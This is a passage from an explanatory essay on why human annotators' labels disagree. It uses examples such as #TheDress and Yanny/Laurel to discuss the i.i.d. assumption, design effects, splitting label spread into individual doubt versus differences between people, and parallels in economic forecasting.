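In another paper titled *#TheDress*, Hesslinger and Carbon (2016) found that blue/black viewers rated plain fields of very pale blue as slightly bluer than white/gold viewers did. When the researchers cut the dress photograph into tiny squares and shuffled them, the two groups' ratings of its blueness came much closer together. This fits the lighting explanation, because shuffling removes clues to the light. But shuffling also makes the dress unrecognisable, so people may have lost clues from the fabric instead.

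Genes seem to account for some of the variation. *Three years of research into #thedress, digested* (Jarrett, 2018) describes a small twin study that tentatively attributed about 34% of it to genetic differences and the rest to environment. Assumptions about the material may also matter. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues found that blurring the photograph, which hides the texture of the cloth, reduced white/gold reports.

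None of this reliably predicts what a given person will see. Jarrett wrote in 2018 that no available test could do so, and quoted a review of 23 studies that reached much the same conclusion. Researchers know far more about how one picture can produce two sets of colours than about why a particular viewer sees one set rather than the other.

### Shoes, socks and a recording

The dress divided people by accident, and it is easier to explain such a case afterwards than to use the explanation to create a new one. Wallisch and Karlovich (2019), in *Disagreeing about Crocs and socks*, set out to build an image that would divide people in the same way. They used pink Crocs (plastic clogs) and white socks under light that was green enough to make the shoes look grey in isolation. Viewers who assume the socks are white can work out that the light is green, discount it and see pink shoes, while those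 who assume the socks are green see grey shoes. People did disagree, and the expectations about the fabric that they had formed from experience predicted what they saw. This is some of the best support for the general explanation, although it implies that assumptions about materials matter as much as assumptions about light.

People also disagree about an accidental photograph of a shoe, which some see as pink with white laces and others as grey with turquoise laces. In *How stable is perception in #TheDress and #TheShoe?*, Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and colleagues (2020) showed it to 42 people, and 26% saw pink and white. When they covered most of the picture in green and showed it to 18 new people, 72% saw pink and white. Red covers should have made more people see grey and turquoise, but they had no detectable effect, and the researchers could not explain why.

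Viewers can also disagree about the colours of the real dress under suitably chosen coloured lights, as Aston, Denisova and colleagues (2020) showed in *Exploring the Determinants of Color Perception Using #Thedress and Its Variants*. The real dress does not divide viewers this way in ordinary light.

In a well-known case involving sound, a short recording of a voice saying "laurel" spread online in May 2018 because many people heard "Yanny". In a Twitter poll with more than 500,000 votes, 53% chose Laurel and 47% chose Yanny. The entropy of that vote is 0.997 bits, almost the maximum for two answers, yet many listeners heard one word clearly and could not hear the other at all.

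The recording contains sounds that fit both words. Its lower frequencies favour "Laurel" and its higher ones favour "Yanny", so boosting one range can change what a person hears. Some of the disagreement therefore came from differences in what reached the listener, since small speakers reproduce low frequencies poorly and many people lose high-frequency hearing as they age. Equipment matters less for the dress. Nearly all of Rabin and colleagues' participants reported the same colours on a phone, a tablet and a monitor, and other laboratories have found that people looking at a single calibrated screen still disagree about the colours.

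### The Necker cube

The dress changes appearance far less often than the Necker cube, which flips every few seconds for most people who keep looking at it. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues had 37 people look at the dress once a day for 14 days, and only two reported a switch. Both normally saw white and gold but saw black and blue for a few seconds. People recorded their own answers at home, so some may have repeated their previous answer out of habit, but flips as frequent as the cube's would have been hard to miss.

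The researchers suggest that the dress's appearance is stable because the image looks like a photograph of a real object, and people expect real objects to keep their colours. A wire-frame cube on a page has no counterpart in nature, so less prevents its apparent direction from changing.

If everyone sees the cube pointing one way 60% of the time, a hundred people's votes will split about 60/40, as in case B. A hundred reports from one person, made at widely spaced moments, will split about the same way. A typical viewer of the dress who reported a hundred times would give the same answer nearly every time.

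## What does it mean for annotators to be independent and identically distributed, and when are they not?

Many papers treat annotators' labels as independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. for short. Suppose n annotators give an item x the labels y₁, y₂, …, yₙ. The assumption is that each label is a separate draw from a single distribution, p(y|x), which gives the probability of each possible label y for that item. "Identically distributed" means that the same probabilities apply to every draw. "Independent" means that if you know those probabilities, seeing some of the labels doesn't help you predict the others. The probability of the whole set is then a product:

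P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x) × … × p(yₙ|x)

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) states this assumption outright and uses the vote share to estimate p(y|x). The vote share is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed votes most probable. If θ is the chance of a "friendly" vote, the probability of a particular sequence of 60 "friendly" and 40 "insulting" votes is θ⁶⁰(1 − θ)⁴⁰, which is highest at θ = 0.6. The standard error of this estimate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about five percentage points.

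### Random people, one label each

The simplest way to get i.i.d. labels is to pick people at random from a large population and have each of them label the item once. They don't need to have the same leanings. Each draw amounts to picking a person and then getting that person's answer, so

p(y|x) = Σ P(person) × p(y|x, person),

where the sum runs over everyone in the population.

In case A of the hand gesture example, everyone is certain, but 60% see the gesture as friendly and 40% see an insult. In case B, everyone is 60% sure it is friendly. A random person answers "friendly" with 60% probability in both cases, so the number of "friendly" votes from 100 random people follows the same binomial distribution, and the vote share is a sound estimate of how the population splits.

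The mistake is to read p(y|x) as each person's own distribution, p(y|x, person). The two are equal in case B. In case A, p(y|x) is 60/40, while p(y|x, person) is 100/0 or 0/100, depending on the person. The labels in case A are i.i.d. only while we don't know who gave them. If we learn that the third annotator is Maria, who always sees an insult, the probability that y₃ is "friendly" drops from 60% to zero.

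The 2022 paper by Baan and colleagues makes this slip in its wording when it calls the distribution of labels "human uncertainty" and, in one place, "human confidence". Baan and colleagues were more careful two years later in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, which calls a single human distribution a simplification because a population can contain groups whose distributions differ greatly from the overall one, as in case A.

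*Subjective Logic Encodings* also questions the common assumption that labels share one distribution, objecting that each label reflects the annotator's own opinion, which may be unsure or unreliable. That is a good reason to record confidence, but it doesn't show that the labels aren't i.i.d. If randomly chosen people each answer once, p(y|x) already averages over their doubts and mistakes.

*Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by giving each labeller a separate distribution and treating pooled labels as a mixture. It measures the distance between two labellers by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. This distance is 1 for two people on opposite sides in case A and 0 for any two people in case B. One vote from each person isn't enough to determine it, since two people in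 case B would still give different answers 48% of the time.

Psychologists have long warned about the same mistake. Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2021), in *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity*, note that if population shares applied to individuals, then in a country where 20% of people smoke, everyone would smoke for 20% of their life. In their example, a spreadsheet has 100 people as rows and 100 occasions as columns. The average down a column matches the average along a row only if everyone follows the same pattern and that pattern stays constant over time, a condition called ergodicity. In case B, every row and column would average about 60% "friendly". In case A, each column would average 60%, but each row would be either 100% or 0%.

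*Statistics is not measurement* calls the inference from samples to individuals the "ergodic fallacy". *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes a case where this inference fails in practice. In an analysis of six samples, fear and avoidance rose together across people, but within some individuals they were unrelated or moved in opposite directions.

Chew and colleagues invent an example in which two annotators label two remarks as offensive or inoffensive on two occasions. The first annotator calls "You're being ridiculous" offensive both times, and the second calls it inoffensive both times. For "Oh, that's just perfect", they disagree on the first occasion and then swap answers on the second. Each remark gets one vote for offensive and one for inoffensive on each occasion, so we can distinguish a steady difference of opinion from two people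 who can't decide only if we know who cast each vote.

### Independent votes can share a mistake

In the formula, votes are independent given the item. If hidden fingers in the photograph mislead everyone in the same way, the votes can still be i.i.d., because the photograph's effect is already part of p(y|x). In another of Chew and colleagues' examples, the claim is that a recent study proves coffee cures depression. Both annotators label it "unverifiable", but the correct label is "false". If everyone in the population would choose "unverifiable", the labels are i.i.d. draws from a distribution that puts all its probability on the wrong answer.

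Labels can therefore be i.i.d. without meeting the conditions of Condorcet's theorem. Collecting more of them makes us surer of how people label the item, but not necessarily of which label is correct.

### Several labels from one person

The assumption fails if one person labels the same item several times and we count the answers as if they came from different people. Let r be the correlation between two labels from the same person. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that lies between people:

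r = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

In case A all the variance is between people, so r = 1. In case B it is all within people, so r = 0.

Correlated labels make an average less precise. If a single label has variance σ², the sum of m labels from one person has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ², because each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of labels adds a covariance of rσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the person's average, a formula that *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) also uses:

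(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. It is the ratio of the variance to what it would be if the labels were independent. Dividing the number of labels by it gives the number of independent labels that would be equally informative about the population.

Suppose 20 people label an image five times each, and r = 0.9. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.6, so the 100 labels carry as much information as 100 / 4.6 ≈ 22 independent labels. For a 60/40 split, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points, compared with about 10 for 100 independent labels. Asking each person once would have given 20 independent labels, so the other 80 labels added the equivalent of about two. Even if each person labeled the image a thousand times, the effective number couldn't exceed 20 / 0.9, or about 22.

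Repeated ratings from one language model have the same problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times. In the median setting, treating the ratings as independent made the estimated standard error 2.7 times too small. Ten ratings therefore gave about as much information as 10 / 2.7², or 1.4, independent ratings.

The right value of r depends on the task. For the dress, 89% of the 28 people whom Lafer-Sousa and colleagues retested repeated their answer, against about 43% expected by chance. Taking the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been gives

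(0.89 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43) ≈ 0.8,

though with so few people this is only a rough figure.

Other judgments are much less stable. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, then repeat the work twice, weeks or months later. The expert had devised the seven labels, yet agreement between the rounds was only 0.17 to 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa across the parts of a text differs from r, and data from one reader can't show how much readers differ. But if r were 0.2 for such a task, the 100 labels in the example would be worth about 56 independent ones.

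Repeat labels are useful for finding out whether r is high, though when it is, they measure a population's split poorly. For telling case A from case B, asking 50 people twice is more informative than asking 100 people once.

### The same people on many items

Most datasets depart from the assumption in another way, because each annotator labels many items. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) describes an i.i.d. dataset as one in which a different, randomly chosen person labels each randomly chosen image. In practice, several people often label each image and each person labels several images, so the labels are clustered by both image and labeller. Gruber and colleagues note that labellers differ in which answers they favour and how consistent they are, and that these differences carry over into the data.

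This is consistent with the point about random people, because differences between annotators break the i.i.d. assumption only when the same person labels more than one image.

Averages don't show how one person's answers to different items are related. Suppose 100 people label two photographs of gestures, and each photograph splits them 50/50. The same 50 people might see a friendly gesture both times, or each person's answer to the first photograph might have no bearing on their answer to the second.

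| Answers to the first and second photograph | Same sides both times | Unrelated splits |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly, friendly | 50 | 25 |
| Friendly, insulting | 0 | 25 |
| Insulting, friendly | 0 | 25 |
| Insulting, insulting | 50 | 25 |
| Vote share for each photograph | 50/50 | 50/50 |

A dataset that stores only vote shares would contain the same numbers for both versions. But a publisher who put both photographs on one poster would offend 50% of viewers in the first version and 75% in the second, again assuming the annotators resemble the viewers.

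The joint pattern can also be evidence about certainty, even if nobody labels anything twice. If everyone were guessing at even odds, the chance that all 100 people would give matching answers to the two photographs is one in 2¹⁰⁰, so the first version all but rules out everyone guessing. The second version is harder to interpret, because we would see it if everyone were guessing, but also if everyone were certain and how people read one gesture were unrelated to how they read the other.

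Real data probably fall between the two versions. *Who and What?* (2026) found that variation in labels may depend more on how individuals respond to certain items than on annotators' characteristics or the items alone. If so, an annotator who is strict about one comment won't reliably be strict about the next, and a single strictness score per person would miss much of the variation. Methods that estimate each annotator's tendencies, such as the Dawid–Skene model, require a record of who gave which label, so they can't be applied to vote shares.

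Reusing annotators also stops errors from cancelling across a dataset. Suppose the same ten people label all 1,000 images, and seven of them are quick to see insults, compared with half the population. The vote shares will then tend to err in the same direction on every image, because all 10,000 labels come from those ten people. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) warns that projects often set no limit on how many labels one person may give, so a dataset may reflect mainly the opinions of its most prolific annotators.

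For *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), researchers showed workers grids of 48 photographs and asked them to select every one that contained a named object. The researchers modelled the number of workers who selected an image as a binomial count, which treats the selections as i.i.d. draws. They acknowledge that some workers are more likely to select or reject images regardless of what the images show, and that leaving this out probably biases their results.

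### A pool that isn't a random sample

Annotators may each give one label, without any contact with each other, and still come from the wrong population. Their labels can then be i.i.d. draws from the distribution of labels among the people who signed up, and collecting more of them will shrink the margin of error without correcting the bias in the estimate.

Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which American workers on Mechanical Turk were younger and more often white than the US population. The two large surveys of the dress, which had opposite majorities, didn't draw people at random either. Gruber and colleagues note that annotators may also choose which items to label. The pool of annotators can therefore change from one image to the next.

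Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, simulated the effect of a skewed pool on 3,000 tweets. They imagined a population in which half the people are strict about offensive language and half are lenient, and moved each group's chance of calling a tweet offensive up or down by as much as 30 percentage points. With the largest shift, a tweet that half the population finds offensive has an 80% chance of that label from a strict annotator and a 20% chance from a lenient one. A pool with two lenient annotators for every strict one would produce an average of

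(2 × 20% + 80%) / 3 = 40%,

and a pool with three for every one would produce 35%.

Their remedy is to weight each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the pool. With six lenient and three strict annotators, each strict label counts twice. In the simulation, this brought the share of offensive labels close to the population's. Models trained on the adjusted labels also predicted the annotators' split about as well as models trained on a balanced pool, though the results were less clear for hate speech, which was rarer.

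Copying labels adds no new people, however. By Kish's formula for weighted samples, the 12 labels after copying are worth

(6 × 1 + 3 × 2)² / (6 × 1² + 3 × 2²) = 144 / 18 = 8

independent ones, fewer than the nine that the annotators gave. The method also works only if someone knows which groups matter and which annotators belong to them, and if the strict annotators in the pool are typical of strict people elsewhere.

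The average label can shift even when the pool contains the right people. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers people who rate AI systems' answers for use in training, and who may judge differently under some working conditions. If a fraction f of labels come from such conditions, which shift them by δ on average, the overall average shifts by f × δ. For example, if 40% of labels come from tired annotators who are ten percentage points more likely to mark a comment toxic, the vote share will be four points too high on average, however many labels are collected.

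### Annotators who influence each other

Independence fails most clearly when annotators see or hear each other's answers. Suppose a labelling page displays one earlier visitor's answer, drawn at random from the case A population, and each new annotator has a 30% chance of copying it. If the displayed answer is "friendly", the expected share of "friendly" votes is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%. If it is "insulting", the expected share is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, and the majority will usually vote "insulting". The average over many such pages would still be 60%, but a project normally has only one page.

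Adding more annotators can't fix this. The probability that two annotators both copy is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and otherwise their answers are unrelated, so the correlation between their answers is 0.09. With 100 annotators, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.09 ≈ 9.9, so their votes carry about as much information as ten independent ones. According to a formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, it would take about 1,000 annotators to match 11 independent ones, and no number of annotators would match 12.

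Raters' labels can be correlated even if they never see each other's answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that raters often work for the same vendor, in the same region and under similar conditions. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is only 0.05, their labels carry about as much information as 91 independent ones.

Colleagues can also pick up each other's habits. Gruber and colleagues describe experts who use people's descriptions of their jobs to assign each job a code from an official list. The experts have formal instructions but also learn unwritten rules from the people they work with. Experts from different institutes gave the same code 57% of the time, while pairs within a single institute agreed about 71% or 84% of the time, depending on the institute. An institute that checked its coders only against each other would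 therefore overestimate how clear the job descriptions are.

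## How much of the spread in labels is individual doubt, and how much is difference between people?

Labels for an item can vary because annotators are each unsure, because they differ from one another, or for both reasons. If we knew every annotator's probabilities, we could divide the variation exactly between the two sources. There are two common ways to do this, one using entropy and the other using variance.

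Return to the photograph of a hand gesture that 60% of people label friendly. Write p for the probability that a particular annotator answers "friendly", and q for the average of p across the population. In case A, 60% of people have p = 1 and 40% have p = 0, while in case B everyone has p = 0.6. Many real crowds probably fall somewhere in between, so we can add a case C, in which 60% of people have p = 0.9 and 40% have p = 0.15. The average is still

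0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6.

### Splitting the entropy

The entropy of the averaged label is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

Since q is the average of p, we can replace the q in front of the first logarithm with p, replace 1 − q in front of the second with 1 − p, and average over people:

H(q) = average of [−p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂(1 − q)].

Next, −p log₂ q equals −p log₂ p + p log₂(p/q), and the same step works for the other term. This gives

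H(q) = average of H(p) + average of [p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The average of H(p) across people measures individual doubt. The rest of the entropy in the crowd's averaged probabilities is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each person's probabilities are from that average. It is zero when everyone has the same p, and positive otherwise.

It also equals the information that the annotator's identity provides about the label. In case A, learning who labelled the photograph removes all 0.971 bits of entropy, and in case B it removes none.

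In case C, a person with p = 0.9 has 0.469 bits of doubt and a person with p = 0.15 has 0.610. The average is

0.6 × 0.469 + 0.4 × 0.610 ≈ 0.525 bits,

which leaves 0.971 − 0.525 ≈ 0.446 bits for differences between people.

### Splitting the variance

For the variance, count "friendly" as 1 and "insulting" as 0. A label from one particular person then has variance p(1 − p), and a label from a random person has variance q(1 − q). The average of p(1 − p) is the average of p, which is q, minus the average of p², which is q² plus the variance of p. Rearranging gives

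q(1 − q) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p across people.

In case C, the spread from individual doubt is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.1275 = 0.105. The spread from differences between people is 0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.45² = 0.135, because the two groups are 0.3 and 0.45 away from the average.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy from individual doubt | 0 bits | 0.971 bits | 0.525 bits |
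| Entropy from differences between people | 0.971 bits | 0 bits | 0.446 bits |
| Total entropy | 0.971 bits | 0.971 bits | 0.971 bits |
| Variance from individual doubt | 0 | 0.24 | 0.105 |
| Variance from differences between people | 0.24 | 0 | 0.135 |
| Total variance | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Doubling each variance gives the probability that two labels differ. In all three cases, two random people give different labels 48% of the time. In case C, one person who answers twice, without remembering the first answer, gives different labels 21% of the time. The share of the variance that lies between people is the correlation r from the previous section, about 0.56 in case C.

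The two methods give different answers about which part is larger in case C. Individual doubt makes up 54% of the entropy but only 44% of the variance, because entropy gives more weight to mild doubt. Someone who is 90% sure has 47% of the maximum possible entropy but 36% of the maximum possible variance. So except in extreme cases such as A and B, the share of the spread that comes from doubt depends on which measure we choose.

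Both formulas are special cases of a more general one, in which the uncertainty of an averaged forecast equals the average uncertainty of the individual forecasts plus their average divergence from the averaged forecast. Krüger (2024) derives this in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* for any proper scoring rule, meaning a way of scoring probability forecasts that never rewards people for misstating their beliefs.

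Krüger favours a family of measures that includes the variance but not the entropy, partly because their disagreement term can be calculated from pairs of people. In case C, two people from opposite groups differ by 0.75, so the variance between people is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.75² = 0.135, as before. The variance is also easier to estimate from repeated labels.

### Why one vote per person can't separate the two

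Real datasets usually contain votes and not everyone's p. If n random people vote once each, their votes are i.i.d., and each is "friendly" with probability q. A particular sequence of k "friendly" and n − k "insulting" votes therefore has probability

qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The formula contains q but nothing else about how p varies between people. Any given set of votes is therefore equally likely to come from either of two populations with the same q, so no calculation on the votes can tell the populations apart. For example, the chance of exactly 60 "friendly" votes out of 100 is 8.1% in each of cases A, B and C.

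More annotators would only make the estimate of q more precise. Even if a million people voted and we knew that q was 0.6, the average individual doubt could still be anything from 0 to 0.971 bits.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. It assumes that each expert has a score they would settle on with unlimited care, and that the score they give includes random noise. The variance of the ratings is then the variance of the settled scores plus the average variance of the noise, and one rating per expert is enough to estimate only their sum. The paper adds a third part, the uncertainty about the average itself, which, unlike the real disagreement, shrinks as more ratings arrive.

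Information about the annotators can help a little. Suppose a dataset records where people live, and the two groups in case C live in different regions. Labels would split 90/10 in one region and 15/85 in the other, so we would know that differences between people account for at least 0.135 of the variance. The remaining 0.105 could still come from individual doubt or from differences between people within each region.

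Individual doubt is easier to separate from disagreement in a group of language models, because each model can output probabilities as well as an answer. Mickus and colleagues calculate both the entropy of the models' votes and the average entropy of each model's probabilities. They calculate only vote-based measures for the human annotators.

### Asking twice

Asking each person to label the same item twice can separate the variance from individual doubt from the variance between people. If a person answers "friendly" with probability p, and their two answers are independent given p, the chance that they answer "friendly" both times is p². Averaged over people, this is q² plus the variance of p, where q is the mean of p. The chance that they switch answers is 2p(1 − p), so half the switching rate estimates the variance from individual doubt.

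| Two answers from each person | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly both times | 60% | 36% | 49.5% |
| One of each | 0% | 48% | 21% |
| Insulting both times | 40% | 16% | 29.5% |

The estimate is fairly rough unless many people answer twice. With 100 people from case C, the observed switching rate would usually fall within about eight percentage points of 21%. The estimated variance from doubt could then be from about 0.065 to 0.145, a range too wide to show whether doubt or difference between people contributes more.

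Two answers per person are not enough to separate the entropy into individual doubt and differences between people. In one hypothetical population, about 34% of people are certain the gesture is friendly, 22% are certain it is insulting, and 44% have p = 0.6. This population would produce the same table of repeated answers as case C, but its average individual doubt is 0.4375 × 0.971 ≈ 0.425 bits, compared with 0.525 in case C. More answers per person would narrow the range of possible values for average individual doubt, but few annotators would want to label the same photograph ten times.

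Memory is a more serious problem. Suppose half the people in case B remember their first answer and repeat it. The switching rate then falls from 48% to 24%, and the calculation attributes half the variance to differences between people, although everyone in case B is the same. A longer gap between the two questions reduces this problem but gives people more time to learn something or change their minds.

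### Asking for a probability

If annotators state their own probabilities, we can calculate both splits directly from one answer per person. Small errors in those probabilities don't matter much. If everyone in case B believes 60%, but half write 50% and half write 70%, the variance between people comes out as 0.01 instead of zero.

Systematic errors can be much worse. If everyone in case C rounded their probability to 0% or 100%, their answers would match those in case A, and a researcher would conclude that nobody had any doubt.

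Stated probabilities and repeated labels may also measure different things. So far, p has meant the chance that a person gives a certain answer. If someone thinks one of two options is 60% likely to be right and always ticks it, their repeated labels will show no doubt, but their stated probability will show 0.971 bits of doubt. Collecting both would show how often this happens, and some studies have collected one or the other.

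Few datasets support a fuller analysis. *Subjective Logic Encodings* reports that no known real dataset covers annotators' confidence, reliability and disagreement together. It demonstrates its method on all three using synthetic labels.

### Do forecasters who agree feel sure?

Economists had a similar problem with inflation forecasts. Many studies used the spread of forecasts to measure "inflation uncertainty", assuming that forecasters who disagreed more were also less sure. *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1992; first published 1987) tested this assumption.

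Researchers used an American survey that had, since 1968, asked professional forecasters for both a single figure, such as next year's inflation, and the chances out of 100 that the figure would fall within each of several ranges. The spread of the single figures shows how much the forecasters disagreed, and the width of each person's probability distribution shows how unsure that person was.

For 1969 to 1981, the standard deviation of the inflation forecasts averaged 0.54 percentage points, and that of an individual's own distribution averaged 0.84. Squaring these gives variances of about 0.29 for disagreement and 0.71 for individual doubt, so doubt made up roughly 71% of the total. This is approximate because the square of an average isn't the average of the squares. For growth in gross national product, the total value of a country's output, the standard deviations were 0.76 and 0.92,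 so doubt made up about 59%. Measuring uncertainty by disagreement alone would have missed more than half of the variance in both cases.

Individual doubt's share of the total changed a lot with how far ahead people were forecasting, so we can't estimate doubt from disagreement by assuming a fixed share. For the shortest forecasts of gross national product, the standard deviations were 0.39 for disagreement and 0.81 for individual doubt. For the longest, they were 1.14 and 0.98. By the same rough calculation, doubt's share of the variance fell from 81% to 42%.

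Disagreement between forecasters and their average individual doubt tended to rise and fall together. When Zarnowitz and Lambros combined forecasts over different horizons, the correlation between the two was 0.53 for inflation and 0.71 for gross national product. However, one extra percentage point of disagreement went with only about 0.2 extra points of doubt. When they compared doubt in this survey with disagreement in another survey of inflation forecasts, the correlations were above 0.8. They took this as support for using disagreement as a substitute for doubt, but warned that they had only 13 years of data to compare.

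Zarnowitz and Lambros suggested one reason why the link between forecasters' disagreement and their individual doubt might be weak. When the future is especially uncertain, forecasters may be more afraid of being wrong alone and so make more similar forecasts. Disagreement would then fall as doubt rose.

Lahiri and Sheng gave another reason in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* (2010). Unpredictable events that would affect every forecast, such as a sudden jump in oil prices, make all forecasters less sure without making them disagree. In Lahiri and Sheng's model, total uncertainty is disagreement plus the variance that forecasters expect from these shared shocks, so disagreement is a good guide to total uncertainty only while that variance stays about the same. Half-hidden fingers in a photograph can similarly make all annotators doubtful at once.

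Later evidence from Europe gives less support for using disagreement as a substitute for uncertainty. Rich and Tracy, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Dallas, followed individual forecasters in the European Central Bank's survey. They found that the relationship between disagreement and uncertainty was too small to matter economically, however volatile the economy was. Some forecasters were persistently less sure than others, while disagreement depended more on the period.

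Forecasters in the same survey recently agreed with each other without being certain. *Inflation and growth* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) reports that their expectations for inflation in 2026 were all close to the bank's 2% target, but each forecaster still considered a wide range of outcomes possible. Individual uncertainty was in the top tenth of its historical range, after adjusting for people's tendency to give wider ranges when they expect inflation to be far from the target. A summary of the single-figure forecasts would make these forecasters look confident.

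Wallis (2005), in *Combining Density and Interval Forecasts*, proposed treating a combined forecast as a mixture, the distribution we get by picking a forecaster at random and then drawing an outcome from that person's probabilities. The mixture's variance is the average individual variance plus the variance of the forecasters' means. This is the formula we used for the annotators and the gesture, with means in place of p. The economists' percentages don't apply to image or text labels, though, because professional forecasters read the same news and can see one another's predictions.

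### Averaging good forecasts makes them too cautious

An average can misrepresent people's knowledge as well as their certainty. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of two or more distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, as long as each has some weight. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

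In an invented example, one annotator sees only a man's face in a set of photographs, and another sees only his hand. The face looks friendly in half the photographs, and the hand independently looks friendly in half. The man means to be friendly in 90% of the photographs where both look friendly, 50% where only one does, and 10% where neither does.

For an annotator who sees only a friendly face, the right probability that the man is friendly is (90% + 50%) / 2 = 70%. For an unfriendly face, it is 30%. The same goes for the annotator who sees only the hand, so both are calibrated. When both say 70%, their average is also 70%, but the man is friendly 90% of the time. The average is too cautious because each annotator has evidence the other lacks, and averaging doesn't combine it.

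The variance between the two annotators' probabilities measures their disagreement. It is 0 when they agree and 0.04 when one says 70% and the other 30%, so it averages 0.02. Each annotator's forecasts imply an expected squared error of 0.21, which matches their actual error. The averaged forecasts imply an error of 0.23, but their actual error is only 0.19. Disagreement makes the average look 0.02 less reliable than the individual forecasts while making it 0.02 more accurate, so the gap of 0.04 is exactly twice the average disagreement. Krüger proves that this relationship holds for the whole family of measures that includes squared error.

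Ranjan and Gneiting propose adjusting the average afterwards with a flexible curve. In this example, the curve would need to turn 70% into 90%, leave 50% unchanged and turn 30% into 10%. But to fit the curve, we need to know the right answers for some items, which is possible if the label describes what the man meant and much harder if it describes how the gesture comes across. The proof also applies only when the individual forecasts are calibrated. If annotators are overconfident, averaging may bring their probabilities closer to the truth.

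### Gradual curves from sudden learners

Psychologists found a similar problem when they averaged the progress of many learners. Suppose 100 animals are learning a task. Each one responds correctly 10% of the time until it catches on, and 90% of the time from then on. If one animal catches on at each trial from 1 to 100, the group's average rises by 0.8 percentage points per trial. Halfway through, the average is 50%, even though every animal is performing at either 10% or 90%.

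At that point, we can split the variance as we did for the gesture. The total is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each animal's own responses have a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the other 0.16 comes from the difference between animals that have learned and those that haven't. A psychologist who saw only the average might conclude that every animal was half trained.

William Estes described the general problem in *The Problem of Inference from Curves Based on Group Data* (1956). Many different sets of individual learning curves can produce the same average curve. The average is still useful because a theory of how individuals learn also predicts what the average should look like. A group curve can therefore show that a theory is wrong, even though it can't show which theory is right.

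In *The Learning Curve* (2004), Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam examined individual records from several standard experiments on pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice. The group averages rose gradually, but most individual animals improved abruptly, often in nearly a single step. The smooth curve came mainly from animals making that step at different times. The researchers therefore recommended measuring how long each animal takes to start responding, instead of estimating a speed of learning from the group's curve. They could analyze animals individually because the experiments had recorded many trials for each one.

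## Are annotators confident when they disagree?

Annotators are usually fairly confident when they disagree, though less so than when they agree. The evidence comes from a few datasets in which researchers asked annotators how sure they were, let them give probabilities or several labels, or asked them the same question twice.

### Asking people how sure they are

The most direct evidence comes from *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026), a study of 225 sentence pairs from a natural language inference benchmark. The first sentence in each pair was the caption of a photograph. For each pair, five people judged whether the second sentence was definitely true given the caption, definitely false, or neither, which the benchmark calls "neutral". Later the same five people judged the second sentence against the photograph itself. Each time, they gave a one-sentence reason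 and rated their confidence in the label from 1 to 6. The resulting 2,250 annotations came from a pool of 21 people, most of them computer science students.

| How the five people voted | Mean confidence with the caption | Mean confidence with the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 5.39 (105 items) | 5.41 (92 items) |
| 4–1 | 4.94 (68 items) | 5.00 (68 items) |
| 3–2 | 4.67 (39 items) | 4.76 (46 items) |
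| 3–1–1 | 4.82 (9 items) | 4.69 (11 items) |
| 2–2–1 | 4.75 (4 items) | 4.62 (8 items) |

With captions, confidence fell from 5.39 when all five people agreed to 4.67 when they split three to two. This drop of 0.72 points is about seven times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance, but it covers only about a seventh of the scale. Disagreement therefore doesn't seem to come only from people who were guessing, which would put confidence on the split items near the bottom of the scale, or only from people who were convinced, which would leave confidence unchanged.

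These are averages for each item, and they can hide an unsure annotator. Ratings of 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4 average 4.6, and so do ratings of 6, 6, 6, 3 and 2. In the second set, three annotators are as sure as the scale allows and two have serious doubts. If those two also voted against the majority, the item would look much less like a disagreement between confident annotators. The averages don't show how often this happened.

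Small panels also hide some disagreement. If 80% of a population would call an item neutral, five random people will all do so about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the item will then count as unanimous. Confidence may therefore fall more steeply with disagreement in the population than the table shows.

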